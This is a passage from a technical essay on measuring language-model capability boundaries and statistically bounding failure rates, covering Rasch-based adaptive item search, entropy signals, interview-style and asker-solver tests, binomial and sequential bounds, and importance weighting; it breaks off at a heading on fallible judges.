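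That simplicity depends on the strong assumption that the log-odds of passing two items differ by the same amount for every model. A model's ability cancels out of the difference, leaving only the gap between the items' difficulties. If one model passes an item about keywords 80 per cent of the time and an item about word limits 40 per cent of the time, and another model does the reverse, no pair of difficulties fits both. When the assumption holds, a tester can compare models that answered different items, which is why Wang and colleagues chose the Rasch model for their system, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation.

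The assumption also determines which items are most informative. If the ability rises by a small amount $\delta$, the pass probability $p$ rises by about $p(1-p)\delta$. The outcome of a single run has variance $p(1-p)$. The information that one run gives about the ability is the square of the first rate divided by the variance, which again comes to $p(1-p)$, and after $N$ runs on an item the standard error of the ability is

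$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The table shows what this means for a model with an ability of 1.

| Item difficulty | Pass probability | Information per run | Runs needed for a standard error of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 40 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 51 |
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 95 |
| −3 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 566 |

An item that the language model nearly always passes takes 14 times as many runs to give the same precision as a boundary item. Items that are too hard are just as inefficient. But this comparison counts only information about the model's ability. If the model unexpectedly fails an easy item, it may have a fault that the Rasch model cannot represent, and a test made up of boundary items will rarely include easy ones.

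### A bank of calibrated items

Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (May 2026) covers four categories: refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following instructions with added conditions, and resisting a user who insists on a false claim. Each category has its own scale, because a model's ability in one is a poor predictor of its ability in another. Among the reference models, Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest ability to refuse harmful requests and the lowest ability to avoid needless refusals.

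The case of instructions with added conditions is the easiest to understand, because a program judges the replies. Wang and colleagues took 823 requests from two published test sets, removed their original conditions, and assembled 83 types of condition to add. Each test item is a request with up to three conditions. For example, it might ask for a description of a town square at dusk that includes the words "horizon" and "fountain" and is between 80 and 120 words long. Requests with exactly three conditions allow about 76 million combinations, although some conditions clash.

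Even a program used as the judge can have bugs. Wang and colleagues compared their own early versions of 25 checks with the original code, found three hidden bugs, and switched to the original code. In the other three categories, the judge is a language model. Running each prompt 40 times averages out the model's random errors but not a consistent bias, which the tester can correct only by comparing some of the model's verdicts with human ones.

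The scale was built from 500 items per category, made by combining requests and conditions at random. Nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered them. Running every model 40 times on every item would take 180,000 runs per category. To reduce this number, each model first answered an item 14 times, and the other 26 runs went ahead only if at least one model had passed some of its runs and failed others. This saved about a third of the runs for instructions with conditions.

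They then kept the items that at least one model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, which left 183 of the 500 items with conditions. Every model's pass rate on the other items was outside that range, so those items gave little information about any of the models. They estimated the nine models' abilities and the 183 items' difficulties together by maximum likelihood from the pass counts, with the average ability set to zero.

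To check the scale, Wang and colleagues refitted it nine times, leaving out one model each time. The order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.978 in every category. The left-out model's estimated ability moved by at most 0.08. Difficulty estimates for individual items were less stable. The median shift for items with conditions was 0.12, and one item in twenty moved by more than 0.5. In each category, at least one item moved by more than 10, which would turn an item a model almost always passes into one it almost never passes.

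Estimates of item difficulty inevitably shift somewhat when data are finite, so Wang and colleagues also simulated results in which the Rasch model holds exactly. The median shift in the real data was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as in the simulations. An item's difficulty therefore depends partly on which models took the test, which the Rasch model rules out. One possible explanation is that the items require several abilities, but Wang and colleagues did not establish the cause.

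### The search for boundary items

Given a new target model, the search looks for items that it passes about half the time. Each round combines a request with some conditions, runs the item on the target and computes a reward from the observed pass rate $\hat p$:

$$r=1-2\,|\hat p-0.5|.$$

An item the model passes half the time gets a reward of 1, and one it always passes or always fails gets 0. A search for failures would instead give the highest reward to items the model always fails.

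The search chooses requests by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against repeating good ones. It keeps a beta distribution for each request, which represents the reward that request is likely to earn, given the results so far. Each round, it draws one random number from every distribution and picks the request with the highest draw. A request that has earned high rewards tends to get a high draw, but an untried request sometimes gets one too.

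Suppose the search picks the town-square request with its two conditions. The request's distribution starts with parameters 0.3 and 0.7, which give an expected reward of 0.30. The target passes 19 of 40 runs, so the reward is 0.95. The search adds 0.95 to the first parameter and 0.05 to the second, and the expected reward rises to 0.625. If the first 14 runs had all passed, the search would have stopped there, recorded a reward of zero, and lowered the expected reward to 0.15.

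The search selects conditions in the same way, and splits the reward equally between those in the item. It also learns how many conditions to use, starting with a strong preference for none. A boundary item strengthens the preference for the number of conditions it contains, an item that is too easy shifts the preference towards one more, and an item that is too hard shifts it towards one fewer. Most of the learning probably concerns the conditions, because with 823 requests and these starting values, a request that has just earned a reward of 0.95 is only about twice as likely to come up next as one the search has never tried.

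For instructions with conditions, an item counts as a boundary item if the target passes between 45 and 55 per cent of its runs. The search stops when it has found 50 boundary items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 consecutive rounds without a new one. Some items will be accepted by luck, because an item with a true pass probability of 0.6 has about a 30 per cent chance of landing in that range over 40 runs.

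### Testing the search on known models

Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine reference models. All nine models then answered the items the search found, which gave each item a difficulty on the existing scale. If the search works, the items it finds for a model should have difficulties close to that model's ability, and stronger models should receive harder items. The rank correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items was between 0.90 and 0.97 in the four categories.

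That result is partly circular, because the target's own answers helped set the difficulties of items chosen for being near its boundary. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the fit using only the other eight models' answers to set each item's difficulty, and the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.97. When they also left out the strongest and weakest models, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, with 0.75 for instructions with conditions. Each correlation is across only seven or nine models, so one or two models can change it a good deal.

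In another check, which did not use the Rasch model, they ranked the nine models by pass rate on each item. The strongest model typically ranked first on the items with conditions that the search had found for it, and the weakest model typically ranked eighth on its own items. We would expect this if the search adapts to its target, since most of the other models should fail an item that the strongest model passes half the time.

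The scale predicted pass rates on individual items much less accurately than it ordered the models. The typical gap between predicted and observed pass rates was mostly two to three times the sampling noise of 0.08. If the gap is 0.20, the Rasch model's own error is about 0.18 after accounting for sampling noise. An item that the scale places on a model's boundary could easily have a true pass probability of 0.3 or 0.7. For Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest reference model at following instructions with conditions, the scale predicted an average pass rate of only 0.35 on the items the search had chosen as its boundary.

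Wang and colleagues tried making the Rasch model more flexible by giving each item its own slope, allowing for lucky guesses, and giving each model two or three abilities instead of one. They hid a tenth of the results, fitted each version to the rest and predicted the hidden part. The versions with several abilities fitted the visible results best but predicted the hidden ones worst, as happens when a formula has too many parameters for the data. The plain Rasch model made the best predictions in three of the four categories, while the version that allows for guessing did better on the fourth, harmful requests. Data from only nine models cannot support a more complex formula, but one may still be closer to the truth.

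### Placing a new model on the scale

A new model needs to answer only part of the bank. The procedure starts with five items spread over the range of difficulty, then repeatedly picks the item most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability. It stops when the estimate settles, or after about 50 items.

Wang and colleagues tried this on five models from families not used to build the scale. Testing each model in four categories gave 20 placements, 13 of which fell within the range of the nine reference models. For those 13, the average gap between the short-test and full-bank estimates was between 0.13 and 0.24, depending on the category. Some gaps were larger. On instructions with conditions, the short test placed IBM's granite-4.1-8b at 0.06 and the full bank placed it at 0.56. For an item of difficulty 0.56, those two estimates predict pass rates of 38 and 50 per cent.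 The full bank also gives only an estimate on the same scale, so this comparison measures what the shorter test loses but cannot show whether the scale is right.

The other seven placements fell outside the range, where the bank has few items near the model's boundary. To fix this, the procedure runs the search on the new model and adds the items it finds to the scale. All nine reference models answer the new items, which takes about 18,000 more runs. Their abilities stay fixed, so their pass rates give the difficulty of each new item. The procedure then re-estimates the new model's ability from the old and new items together.

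Wang and colleagues completed this step for six of the seven. The table gives the estimates based on the full bank. Each revised estimate has a stated standard error between 0.02 and 0.03.

| Category | Model | Range of reference models | Before new items | After new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Harmful requests | phi-4 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.26 |
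| Harmful requests | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −0.76 to 1.05 | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| Needless refusals | Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.27 to 0.81 | −2.20 | −2.22 |
| Instructions with conditions | Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Insistent false claims | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 | 2.96 |

Three of the six estimates barely moved, but Falcon's estimate for instructions with conditions rose by 0.38, more than 13 times its stated standard error of 0.028. The old and new estimates share all 183 original items, so they should have been almost identical if the standard error covered every source of error. The 49 new items raised the combined estimate to 1.76, so on their own they must imply an ability above 1.76.

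Like the intervals for the addition curve, this standard error covers only random variation between runs and assumes that the difficulties and the Rasch model are correct. If the Rasch model is wrong, different sets of items give different ability estimates, and more runs make each estimate more precise without reducing the differences between them. Estimating the ability on several separate sets of items and measuring how much the results vary would give a more realistic margin of error.

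Wang and colleagues limited the length of replies, which may also have distorted Falcon's result. Falcon hit the limit in 22 per cent of its runs on the original items with conditions, and those runs passed much less often than the others. In the researchers' worst-case calculation, the limit could have lowered Falcon's pass rate by 9 percentage points, which corresponds to almost 0.4 on the ability scale when the pass rate is near one half. Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the limit in nearly half its runs in this category. Both models write out long chains of reasoning before answering, so a boundary measured under a length limit depends partly on that limit.

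The decision to extend the scale also depends on the short test, which can be wrong. By default, the procedure starts a search only when the estimate is more than 0.5 beyond the reference range. Falcon's final estimates on instructions with conditions were 1.28 from the short test and 1.38 from the full bank, both within that margin. For insistent false claims, the short test put Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, well inside the range, but the full bank put it at 3.13, well outside. If the procedure had run automatically, it might have left both estimates unchanged.

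It would also be hard to estimate item difficulties for a much stronger target model. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 at following instructions with conditions. The best reference model, at 0.96, would pass an item on that model's boundary less than 2 per cent of the time, or less than once in 40 runs on average. The difficulty estimates for new items would then depend on a few lucky passes. The procedure discards new items that the reference models always fail, so a tester would need stronger reference models to extend the scale that far.

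### Using the model's uncertainty

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation needs a reference panel and a great many runs. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, look for a signal in the target model's own output instead. Before each word or part of a word, called a token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The entropy of those probabilities,

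$$E=-\sum_w P(w)\log P(w),$$

is low when the model strongly favours one continuation and high when many are about equally likely. Wang and Lu class a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy of the reply is at most 40, and beyond it if the entropy is at least 170.

A second, larger model writes the questions, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which ones to choose. Its reward is the absolute change in entropy from one reply to the next. Wang and Lu ran this method on three fairly small models: ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA 7B-Chat. The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot work with an API that returns only text.

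However, high entropy may not mean ignorance. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, the formula cannot give more than 11 for any one token, so values of 40 and 170 are presumably totals over the whole reply. A long reply would then score higher than a short one even if the model were equally sure of every word. The examples fit this explanation. The model was "within" its knowledge when asked which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War, a question with a short answer, and "beyond" it when asked whether human creativity has limits, a question that has no single correct answer and invites a long reply. A confidently wrong answer would also count as knowledge, because its entropy is low.

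The reward is also flawed because it is highest when the agent jumps between a very low-entropy reply and a very high-entropy one, so the agent has no incentive to settle on questions in between. Only about 20 per cent of more than 2,000 replies had an entropy between 40 and 170. Wang and Lu conclude that the transition zone is narrow, but the reward could produce the same pattern even if the zone were wide.

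Wang and Lu tested entropy against independent labels, using three sets of questions that people had sorted into answerable and unanswerable. Averaged over the two kinds, entropy scored between 67 and 70 per cent, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the best alternative on each set. This supports entropy as a rough detector of unanswerable questions, but many of the questions a model gets wrong are answerable.

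They compared the generated questions with one of the human-written sets and found that the three models scored similarly on both, but they did not check the answers to the generated questions. In a second comparison, which again used entropy to measure success, human experts reached low-entropy replies faster than the agent, and random questions from a popular science book did not reach them within 50 rounds. None of these tests shows that the models answer correctly on one side of the boundary and wrongly on the other.

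### Adjusting difficulty in an interview

In *JudgeAgent*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) model their test on a job interview. The target first answers a batch of three questions from an existing benchmark. GPT-4.1 then asks follow-up questions for up to three rounds, and their difficulty depends on the target's average score. A correct answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one, and questions with no label count as medium. The next question is easy if the average is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 but no more than 1, and hard if it is above 1.

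Suppose the target gets all three opening questions right and each round adds one question. The average is 1.5, so the next question is hard. If the target gets that wrong, the average falls to 1.125 and the level stays at hard. A second wrong answer lowers the average to 0.9, and the level drops to medium. With so few rounds, the interview shows only roughly which of the three levels suits the target.

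The difficulty levels are also just instructions to the question writer. An easy question should ask for a fact from a source text, a medium one should require some inference, and a hard one should require complex analysis. To keep the questions on topic but not repetitive, the system takes background material from a network of linked terms. A question about an abdominal injury can lead to others about a ruptured spleen or a damaged duodenum, which helps show whether a mistake by the target was isolated.

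The evidence that the interview finds the target's limits is indirect. After the interview, GPT-4.1 writes advice on the weaknesses it found, without giving the correct answers, and the target answers the original questions again. On medical exam questions, the accuracy of GLM4-Flash, the weakest of the four targets, rose from 80.1 to 92.8 per cent. It rose to 89.7 per cent when a fixed rule set the difficulty instead of the adaptive one, and to 86.5 per cent without follow-up questions. For GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, adapting the difficulty added only about half a percentage point.

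These gains show that the advice is useful, but not where the boundary lies, because good advice can help a model even when the interviewer has misjudged its limits. Shi and colleagues say that the advice also helped beyond the original questions, but that result also tests the advice, not the estimated boundary. GPT-4.1 both writes the questions and marks the answers, so an error in its medical knowledge could affect both. It was also one of the four target models.

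### Can a model write a question of a given difficulty?

JudgeAgent relies on GPT-4.1 to write a hard question when told to. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, August 2026) tests that skill directly, for mathematics. A model called the asker has to write a question that exactly one of two other models, the solvers, can answer. It may first put four trial questions to both solvers and read short summaries of their replies.

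In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the asker, and the solvers were a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 27 billion. Both solved a problem on remainders and another on a sequence. The asker then asked how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C avoid the pair "AB". The larger model correctly answered 2,584, and the smaller one answered 1,393. After a fourth trial question, which both solved, the asker returned to this weakness with the same problem for six-letter strings of A, B, C and D. The larger model correctly answered 2,911 and the smaller one failed again, so the session counted as a success.

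Pratt and colleagues tested five askers on all 190 pairs of 20 solvers, with ten sessions per pair for each asker. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best asker, succeeded in 44.9 per cent of sessions, and the worst succeeded in 25.2 per cent. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 questions without any trial rounds, and every pair attempted all of them, it succeeded in 16.3 per cent of cases, and the question was too easy in 82 per cent. Most of its success therefore came from seeing how the two solvers responded, which favours methods that adapt to the target over a fixed set of "hard" questions.

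Each solver answers the final question only once, so some successes are due to luck. If both solvers have a pass probability of one half, exactly one of them will be right half the time, even though the question does not separate them. Pratt and colleagues found that the weaker solver was the one that answered correctly in 75 of 853 successes, or 8.8 per cent. They defined the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers in the same ten sessions, which lowers this figure. But with four or five successes per pair, luck alone would still produce a figure of about 30 per cent, so most of the successes reflect real differences between the solvers.

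Pratt and colleagues also checked the difficulty of the questions independently. For one easy pair of solvers and one hard pair, they gave the askers' questions to a model that belonged to neither pair. It failed clearly more often on the questions the strongest askers had written for the hard pair. The weaker askers' questions showed little or no difference. Marking all the sessions again with Claude Opus 5, a model from a different developer, changed no asker's success rate by more than 0.6 percentage points.

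Success was most common when one solver was much larger than the other, and least common when both were strong, in which case Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions tended to be too easy. A tester who uses one strong model to write boundary questions for another is therefore likely to get questions that the target nearly always passes. The tester has to measure the pass rates before treating any of these questions as evidence of where the boundary lies.

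## When do test results amount to a bound on the failure rate?

As the addition example showed, a failure boundary does not determine the failure rate in use. A tester can bound that rate by drawing inputs at random from the operating distribution, running the model on them and counting the failures. The simple calculation that turns this count into a bound is invalid if the tester chooses inputs based on earlier results, keeps testing until the results look good, or relies on a judge that makes mistakes. Statistical methods can correct for these problems, but most of them require extra queries.

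### The limit from a random sample

Let $r$ be the failure rate under the operating distribution. If the tester draws $n$ inputs independently and runs the model once on each, the chance that every one passes is $(1-r)^n$. Suppose they all do pass. The tester can then rule out any value of $r$ that would have made a clean result less than 5 per cent likely, which leaves

$$r\le 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=300$ the limit is 0.99 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A tester needs 299 clean draws to claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, 2,995 to claim one below 0.1 per cent, and 29,956 to claim one below 1 in 10,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates the figure of 2,995 for the false alarms of a detector of AI-written text.

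The 95 per cent confidence level means that a tester who follows the procedure will state a limit below the true failure rate at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular model is safe. The draws also have to be independent. 300 prompts made by rewording 30 originals contain much less information than 300 separate draws. A tester who ran ten prompts 30 times each would learn a lot about those ten prompts but little about the rest.

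If the model fails $k$ times, the upper limit $r_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would be only 5 per cent likely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}r_U^{\,j}(1-r_U)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

This is the exact binomial limit, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Software usually computes it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the matching lower limit, with parameters $k$ and $n-k+1$, in pass-or-fail tests of self-improving AI agents. For 300 draws, the upper limit is 0.99 per cent with no failures, 1.57 per cent with one and 3.5 per cent with five.

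Planning on a sample with no failures is risky, because even a good model fails sometimes. The table shows how many draws a tester needs to claim a failure rate below 1 per cent when the plan allows some failures, and how likely a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent is to pass under each plan.

| Failures allowed | Draws needed | Chance that the model qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
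| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

All five plans give the same protection against accepting a bad model, but the larger ones are less likely to reject a good one. A sample can also be too small to support any useful claim, however well the model does. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML workshop, 2026) applied this reasoning to published evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability, and found that several widely cited ones were statistically underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

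### Very low failure rates

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how far a clean result should shift a tester's beliefs. In one example, a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a benchmark. If the tester was unsure whether the model's rate of harmful replies was 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 14. If the two rates were 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the factor is only 1.3. When one rate is half the other, as in these examples, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

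Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

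$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

At $t=t_0$ this is one half. For even odds of another billion hours without failure, the observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years. The rule of three is stricter and requires three billion hours.

An observer with good reasons for confidence could do less testing, but most of the assurance would then come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing. They found that a developer's track record and methods could justify only modest confidence. They also rejected the assumption that software behaves smoothly, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. That objection applies to any surrogate that assumes nearby inputs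 behave alike.

Queries to a language model cost much less than flying hours, and a tester with an automatic judge can easily afford 30,000 of them, but that may not be enough for a large service. At 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 10,000 failures a day.

### Search first, then confirm

A boundary search does not draw its inputs from the operating distribution, so the binomial limit does not apply to its results. The share of failures among its queries can be far higher than the failure rate in use, as in the runway study, where it was about 100 times the estimated rate. It can also be too low, since a search stuck in an easy region may return 300 passes in a row while leaving other regions untested.

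*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) finds that a search of this kind can show that a weakness exists, but can't support any conclusion about average performance when the sampling is arbitrary. To show a weakness, the tester must reject the hypothesis that the model meets some minimum score on every group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of use. The tester may choose any group at any time, using everything learned so far, as long as each test input is drawn at random from the chosen group. In some of the paper's experiments, about 20 observations were enough to reach a conclusion.

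A search that finds nothing supports the much weaker claim that this tester's strategy did not find a failing group. To conclude that no such group exists, the tester has to assume that the strategy would eventually have found one. Zhou and colleagues prove that this inference is valid for strategies with that property, in the limit of a large testing budget. Some strategies have this property in theory, including plain random sampling combined with a suitable estimate of performance on each input, but a person trying out ideas may not search in a way that has it.

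The usual solution is to separate searching from measuring. The tester first searches freely and uses the results to decide what to claim. After fixing the claim, the model version, the judge and the sample size, the tester draws a confirmation sample from the operating distribution. These new inputs are independent random draws regardless of what happened during the search, so the binomial limit holds.

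Suppose a search suggests that a model adds numbers reliably up to a certain length, and the developer decides to send longer sums to a calculator. The tester draws 1,049 fresh sums from those the model will still handle, in proportion to how often users send them. If five or fewer are wrong, the failure rate on such sums is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If eight are wrong and the developer responds by lowering the cut-off, the sample has become part of the search because its results influenced the new claim, so the tester needs to draw another 1,049 fresh sums within the new cut-off.

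### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a model's true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent, so that "below 1 per cent" is false. A tester who draws 299 inputs and then stops has a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures and making the false claim. But a tester who sees one failure may carry on to 473 draws, where the table allows one failure, and then to 628 and 773, where it allows two and three. Each limit is correct on its own, but the chance of making the false claim at one of the four points is about 10.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues note that an ordinary test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually if it is checked continuously with no end date.

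Sequential tests allow a tester to check after every draw. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The tester chooses a threshold, say $r_0=1$ per cent, and a lower rate that a good model should achieve, say $r_1=0.2$ per cent. A running score $L$ starts at 1 and changes after each draw:

$$L\leftarrow L\times\begin{cases}(1-r_1)/(1-r_0)\approx1.008&\text{after a pass,}\\ r_1/r_0=0.2&\text{after a failure.}\end{cases}$$

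The tester claims that the failure rate is below 1 per cent as soon as $L$ reaches 20. If the true rate is exactly 1 per cent, the average multiplier is $0.998+0.002=1$, so $L$ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is higher, the gambler's odds are worse. The risk of a false claim is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the tester checks $L$.

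With no failures, the sequential test ends after 373 draws, compared with 299 for the fixed sample, and each failure adds about 200. It saves draws when a good model fails occasionally. If the true failure rate is 0.2 per cent, the sequential test needs about 620 draws on average. A fixed test would need 913 draws, with four failures allowed, to give the same model a 96 per cent chance of qualifying. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found savings of up to 40 per cent when the capability was absent.

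Wald's original test also stops, without rejecting the hypothesis under test, when $L$ falls low enough. Without that lower limit, it belongs to a family of tests based on e-values, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as non-negative quantities whose average is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use a betting argument of this type to bound the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure. They focus on new kinds because a developer can often fix those that testing has already revealed. This chance cannot rise as testing continues, so a bound supported by earlier sessions still holds for later ones. In simulations based on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, with the failures sorted into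 538 kinds, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10 per cent. The bound does not count failures of kinds already seen, which the model may continue to produce.

### Many claims from one round of tests

Suppose a tester checks 20 dangerous capabilities and reports a rate "below 1 per cent" for each one that passes. If all 20 true rates are exactly 1 per cent and the tests are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass by luck.

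The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error equally among the 20 claims, so each must meet a standard of 0.25 per cent. With no failures, this raises the number of draws per capability from 299 to 597. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on the Simes test, which sorts the p-values and compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05k/20$. It is less strict, but it needs assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. On its own, it shows only that at least one capability has a failure rate below the threshold.

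The tester needs no correction if they will make only one claim, that all 20 failure rates are below 1 per cent, and will make it only if all 20 tests pass. If that claim is false, at least one capability has a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, and its test had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Testers do need the correction if they report whichever capabilities pass.

### Correcting for the tester's choice of inputs

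A confirmation sample drawn from the operating distribution may contain very few of the inputs that worry the tester most. Importance weighting lets the tester draw more of those inputs and correct the estimate afterwards. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the model fails on input $x$. Then

$$r=\sum_x p(x)f(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal distribution $q$, with each failure multiplied by the weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$. The tester can therefore draw $n$ inputs from $q$ and estimate the failure rate as

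$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. This works only if $q$ is above zero wherever the model can fail in use.

In an invented example, 99 per cent of the inputs a model receives in use are of a common kind and 1 per cent are of a rare kind. A tester tries 500 of each and sees 1 failure on the common kind and 100 on the rare kind.

| Kind | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
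|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 100 | 2.00 |

The raw failure rate is 10.1 per cent (101 in 1,000), and the weighted rate is about 0.4 per cent (3.98 in 1,000). About half the failures in use would come from the rare 1 per cent of inputs. A plain random sample of 1,000 would have included only about ten of those inputs.

The weighted estimate is no more precise than one from a plain random sample. Both have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, mostly because the rate on common inputs depends on a single failure. Adding separate exact limits for common and rare inputs, each at 97.5 per cent confidence, gives an upper bound of about 1.3 per cent, more than three times the estimate. Oversampling rare inputs helped the tester find where the model fails, but sending most queries to common inputs would have given a tighter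 bound.

A badly chosen proposal distribution makes the problem much worse. If the tester had drawn 99 per cent rare inputs and 1 per cent common ones, each failure on a common input would have had a weight of 99. One such failure in 1,000 queries would have added 9.9 percentage points to the estimate.

Weighting also requires the tester to know $p/q$. Nobody can calculate this ratio for an individual prompt written by a language model, so in practice testers weight by category. They must then assume that the test inputs in each category resemble the real ones.

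Li and colleagues show how to combine weighting with a search. The tester may change the proposal distribution after every query, as long as its probabilities are known and the weights never exceed a fixed limit. If each query has at least an even chance of coming from the operating distribution, no weight exceeds 2. The tester enters the weighted failures into the sequential test, with smaller bets. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring input, like Moss and colleagues' exploration rule, does not draw inputs at random, so its queries can guide the random draws but cannot count towards the bound.

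### Several operating distributions at once

A model may serve many groups of users who send different inputs. Wu and colleagues call each group's input distribution an environment, and ask how many queries a tester needs to estimate the failure rates in all $m$ environments to within $\varepsilon$, with a total error probability of at most $\delta$. If the environments have no inputs in common, the number must grow at least as fast as $m/\varepsilon^2$, because results from one give no information about another. If they overlap, the tester can estimate every failure rate from one shared sample by weighting it differently for each environment.

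The cost depends on how well a single proposal distribution can cover every environment. The χ² divergence measures the mismatch between an environment $p_i$ and a proposal $q$:

$$\chi^2(p_i\|q)=\int\left(\frac{dp_i}{dq}-1\right)^2dq.$$

Adding 1 to this gives the average squared weight under $q$. The χ²-radius is the mismatch that remains for the worst-covered environment when the tester has chosen the best possible proposal:

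$$V=\inf_q\max_i\chi^2(p_i\|q).$$

Suppose one customer sends 60 per cent invoices and 40 per cent letters, and another sends the reverse. An even mixture of the two gives weights of 1.2 and 0.8, whose average square is 1.04, so $V=0.04$. If the splits are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, $V$ rises to 0.96. For $m$ environments with no inputs in common, $V$ is $m-1$.

Wu and colleagues prove that the tester can estimate all the failure rates with

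$$n=O\!\left(\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

queries. The tester draws inputs from the best proposal and computes weighted results for every environment. For each environment, the weighted results have the right average, and their variance is at most $1+V$. A plain mean could still go badly wrong if one failure had an enormous weight, so the tester splits the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With at least $8(1+V)/\varepsilon^2$ queries in a block, Chebyshev's inequality puts the chance that its average is off by more than $\varepsilon$ at no more than one in eight. The median is wrong only if about half the blocks are wrong together, and a number of blocks proportional to $\log(2m/\delta)$ reduces the chance of this to $\delta/m$. Adding up that chance over $m$ environments gives $\delta$.

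For the two customers with nearly opposite inputs, $1+V$ is 1.96, so a shared sample needs almost as many queries as two separate ones. The saving is large when many environments are similar. With $\delta=0.05$, going from one environment to 100 raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 7.6, so 100 similar environments need about two and a half times as many queries as one. Wu and colleagues show that some growth with $\log m$ is unavoidable, even when $V$ is at most 1 and the tester chooses queries adaptively.

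They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries. Let $S_q$ be the largest average squared weight over the environments, which is at least $1+V$. A tester who draws independently from a fixed proposal $q$ needs at least on the order of $S_q/\varepsilon^2$ queries, provided that no single weight exceeds a constant times $S_q/\varepsilon$. To prove this, they construct two models whose failure rates in one environment differ by $2\varepsilon$, but whose results on inputs from $q$ are almost indistinguishable in a smaller sample. A similar bound holds for adaptive testers under a corresponding condition.

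The condition excludes environments that differ from $q$ only on inputs that $q$ rarely produces. For example, a region with probability $\eta$ in one environment and $\eta^3$ under $q$ can make the χ² divergence arbitrarily large as $\eta$ shrinks, but it adds at most $\eta$ to the failure rate, so a tester could ignore it. Whether the lower bound holds without the condition is an open question.

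The theorem shows how the number of queries grows, but it is a poor guide to sample sizes for reliable models. For $\varepsilon$ of one percentage point and $V=0.96$, a single block in the proof has about 157,000 queries, whereas 299 draws with no failures can put one failure rate below 1 per cent. The theorem has to cover models that fail half the time, whose failure rates are much harder to estimate. It also assumes that the tester knows every environment's distribution. It concerns average failure rates, since the same paper proves that testing cannot in general certify correctness on every input.

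### When the judge makes mistakes

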